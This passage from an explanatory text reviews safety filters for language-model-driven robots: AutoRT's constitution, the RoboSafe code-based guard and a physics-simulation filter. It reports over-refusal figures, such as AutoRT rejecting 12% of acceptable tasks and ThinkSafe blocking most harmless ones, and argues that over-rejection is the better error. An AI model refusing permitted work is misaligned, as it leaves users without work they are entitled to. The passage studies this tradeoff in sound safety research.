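The embodiment rules describe what the robot's body can't do, which SayCan handled with the affordance score. The other two groups mostly concern harm. AutoRT lists the groups separately, but a task that breaks a rule in any of them is rejected in the same way. In the prompt's worked examples, "peel the banana" fails because it takes two hands, and "Pick person" fails because a robot may not harm a person. AutoRT calls this whole step "affordance" filtering, so the word covers harm here as well as feasibility.

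The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues dropped his clause against allowing harm through inaction, because their robots have limited agency and they did not want to bias them. They also put self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to ask for something that endangered the robot than the other way round.

The safety rules are broad. Taken literally, the ban on tasks involving humans would rule out the last step of most SayCan errands, bringing something to the user. The ban on sharp objects keeps a robot from leaving a knife near a child, but also from putting one away. The list has gaps too. The main text mentions discouraging the robots from handling fragile objects, but the printed rules don't mention fragile objects.

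In 64 ordinary scenes, the language model proposed 259 tasks. The researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable, and the filter rejected 17 of those, or 55%. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, or 12%, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Rejecting too much is the better error for AutoRT, because a robot that chooses its own tasks can try another one, but a user who had asked for one of those 28 tasks would have been refused.

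All 14 unsuitable tasks that got through came from a prompt for tasks with varied and dexterous movements that human operators would carry out. The operators refused to do these 14 tasks.

The researchers also set up five scenes with sharp items, people and lifelike toy animals. The AutoRT project page reports that 83% of tasks were valid with the constitution, compared with 18% without it. The 83% applies when both the proposal prompt and the filter prompt contained the rules. When only the proposal prompt contained them, 70% of tasks were valid, and when only the filter prompt did, 57% were. When the proposal prompt already contained the rules, adding the filter removed 10 of 15 unsuitable tasks and 10 of 35 suitable ones.

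"Valid" means both safe and feasible, so the figures don't show how many harmful tasks the rules stopped. An infeasible proposal, such as peeling a banana, and a harmful one, such as poking someone with a pen, would both count as invalid.

AutoRT's language model reads a written description of the room, so a knife that the description omits can't trigger a rule. The researchers warn that objects invented in the description can also cause errors, and that the model isn't guaranteed to follow its prompt. As further protection, the robots paused if the force on a joint passed a limit, a person kept them in sight unless their area was barricaded, and staff regularly removed unsafe objects.

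### Safety rules that run as code

AutoRT's rules forbid whole categories of objects, but many hazards depend on the situation. For example, it is fine to switch on a microwave unless there is a fork inside. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a model writes a check for the situation and a Python interpreter runs it. The guard is separate from the planner and needs only the user's instruction, the current observation and the planner's proposed action.

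Before each action, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tests) lists the visible objects and properties such as sharpness. It then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier ones, explains whether the proposed action is dangerous, and turns its reasoning into conditions that a program can test, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. The guard blocks the action if any condition signals danger:

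block = φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φ_k

where each φ is 1 if it detects a danger and 0 otherwise. A single 1 is enough, and nothing in the formula lets a good fit to the request make up for it.

A second set of checks covers dangers that develop over several steps. At the start of a task, the guard model reads the instruction and lists the necessary precautions. Some actions must come before others, such as taking the fork out before starting the microwave. Others must follow an action immediately or, like turning off the stove, within a set number of steps. If the robot's recent actions break one of these conditions, the guard inserts the missing step and lets the robot continue instead of stopping it.

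The researchers tested the guard in a simulated home on SafeAgentBench, the set of hazardous household tasks mentioned earlier, with three planning programs built on GPT-4o. They compared it with four earlier guards. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, Poex adds safety rules to the planner's prompt, AgentSpec enforces rules that people wrote beforehand, and GuardAgent was designed for software agents. The figures are averages over the three programs:

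| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe stopped nearly as many dangerous tasks as RoboSafe, but with it the robot could complete only about a quarter of the harmless ones. AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely interfered with harmless tasks, but they let two-thirds of the dangerous ones through. With RoboSafe, the robot completed about seven fewer harmless tasks in every hundred than it did without a check. This differs slightly from the rate at which RoboSafe blocks harmless actions, because one wrong block can make a task with many steps fail.

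Many of the dangerous tasks are dangerous as stated, such as pouring water on a laptop or breaking a mug in the sink. They test whether the guard refuses bad instructions. A reasonable instruction that the planner carries out badly may be harder to catch. On the longer tasks, where the danger lay in the sequence or timing of steps, the planners produced a safe plan on average 10% of the time without a guard, 36.7% with RoboSafe, and between 6% and 9.3% with each of the other guards.

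Running a check as code makes the result repeatable and lets a person read the rule afterwards, but it doesn't make the rule correct. Even a flawless program will report that the microwave is empty if the vision model fails to detect the fork. The memory can also carry mistakes forward, because the guard stores any new check whose code ran without errors, even if the judgement behind it was wrong.

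RoboSafe reduces how much designers need to foresee, but they still need to foresee some dangers. The memory started with eight example cases, which a language model generated from the benchmark's training portion, so the test hazards probably resembled them. After that, the guard model has to recognise each new danger itself, which the models in the household benchmarks often failed to do unless someone stated the rule. In tests on a real arm, the guard stopped both staged cases, swinging a knife and dropping a wooden cube from a height.

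### Simulating a movement before making it

Some dangers depend on physical quantities that can't be read from a label or a picture, such as how heavy a box is. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that checks a planned movement by first running it in a physics simulator. In the paper's test, one robot arm lifts a box and hands it to another. The filter has an exact model of the robots but only rough estimates of the box's mass and how slippery it is.

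The filter simulates the whole movement once, using the best guess for both quantities. At each moment it computes how close the system is to failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the grip, it compares the sideways force on the box with the force at which the box would start to slide. For the motors, it compares the torque in use with the maximum. It takes the higher of the two values as the danger at that moment.

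Simulating the whole movement for every possible box would take too long. The filter therefore picks the most dangerous moments and recalculates only those for many combinations of mass and friction, 2,304 in this test. The safety score for a moment is the average danger, weighted by how plausible each combination is:

S = ∫ p(θ) · g(θ) dθ

Here θ is a combination of mass and friction, p(θ) is its probability and g(θ) is the danger. The filter blocks the movement if S reaches 0.75 at any of these moments.

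With the initial rough estimates, the score was 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so the filter flagged the plan. Johansson and colleagues then simulated the robot probing the box by narrowing the range of likely masses and friction values. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed. The filter had blocked the movement because too little was known about the box, and a cautious test could supply that information. None of the other systems can turn a blocked action into an approved one by learning more about the object.

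However, averaging can hide serious risks. Suppose the danger is 0.6 for 70% of the plausible boxes and 1 for the other 30%, which would slip and fall. The average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, so the movement still passes. As with multiplying scores, good results in some cases offset bad ones in others. A limit on the share of boxes that would slip would avoid this problem.

The slip score is set to 0 while a gripper is first making contact or both arms are holding the box, because some sliding may be necessary then. A designer has to identify such exceptions for every task, and the filter would miss a dangerous slip during one of them.

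Johansson and colleagues tested one task in simulation and checked two moments of it, so their results don't show how often the filter would block harmless movements. They had no safe fallback movement for the robot to switch to, and they say the method gives no absolute guarantee. Speed is another obstacle, because their desktop computer ran the simulation at 1.8 times real time, while their estimate of what the filter could handle in practice assumes ten times real time and 100 parallel processes.

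Dropping a box or overloading a motor also makes the task fail, so a good affordance score would already be low for many of the movements this filter blocks. The filter adds a safety margin and takes some account of the robot's uncertainty. Its designers can replace the danger measure with any other quantity the simulator computes, such as the distance between a knife and the edge of a table. To protect a child, they would have to include a child in the simulation and set a minimum safe distance.
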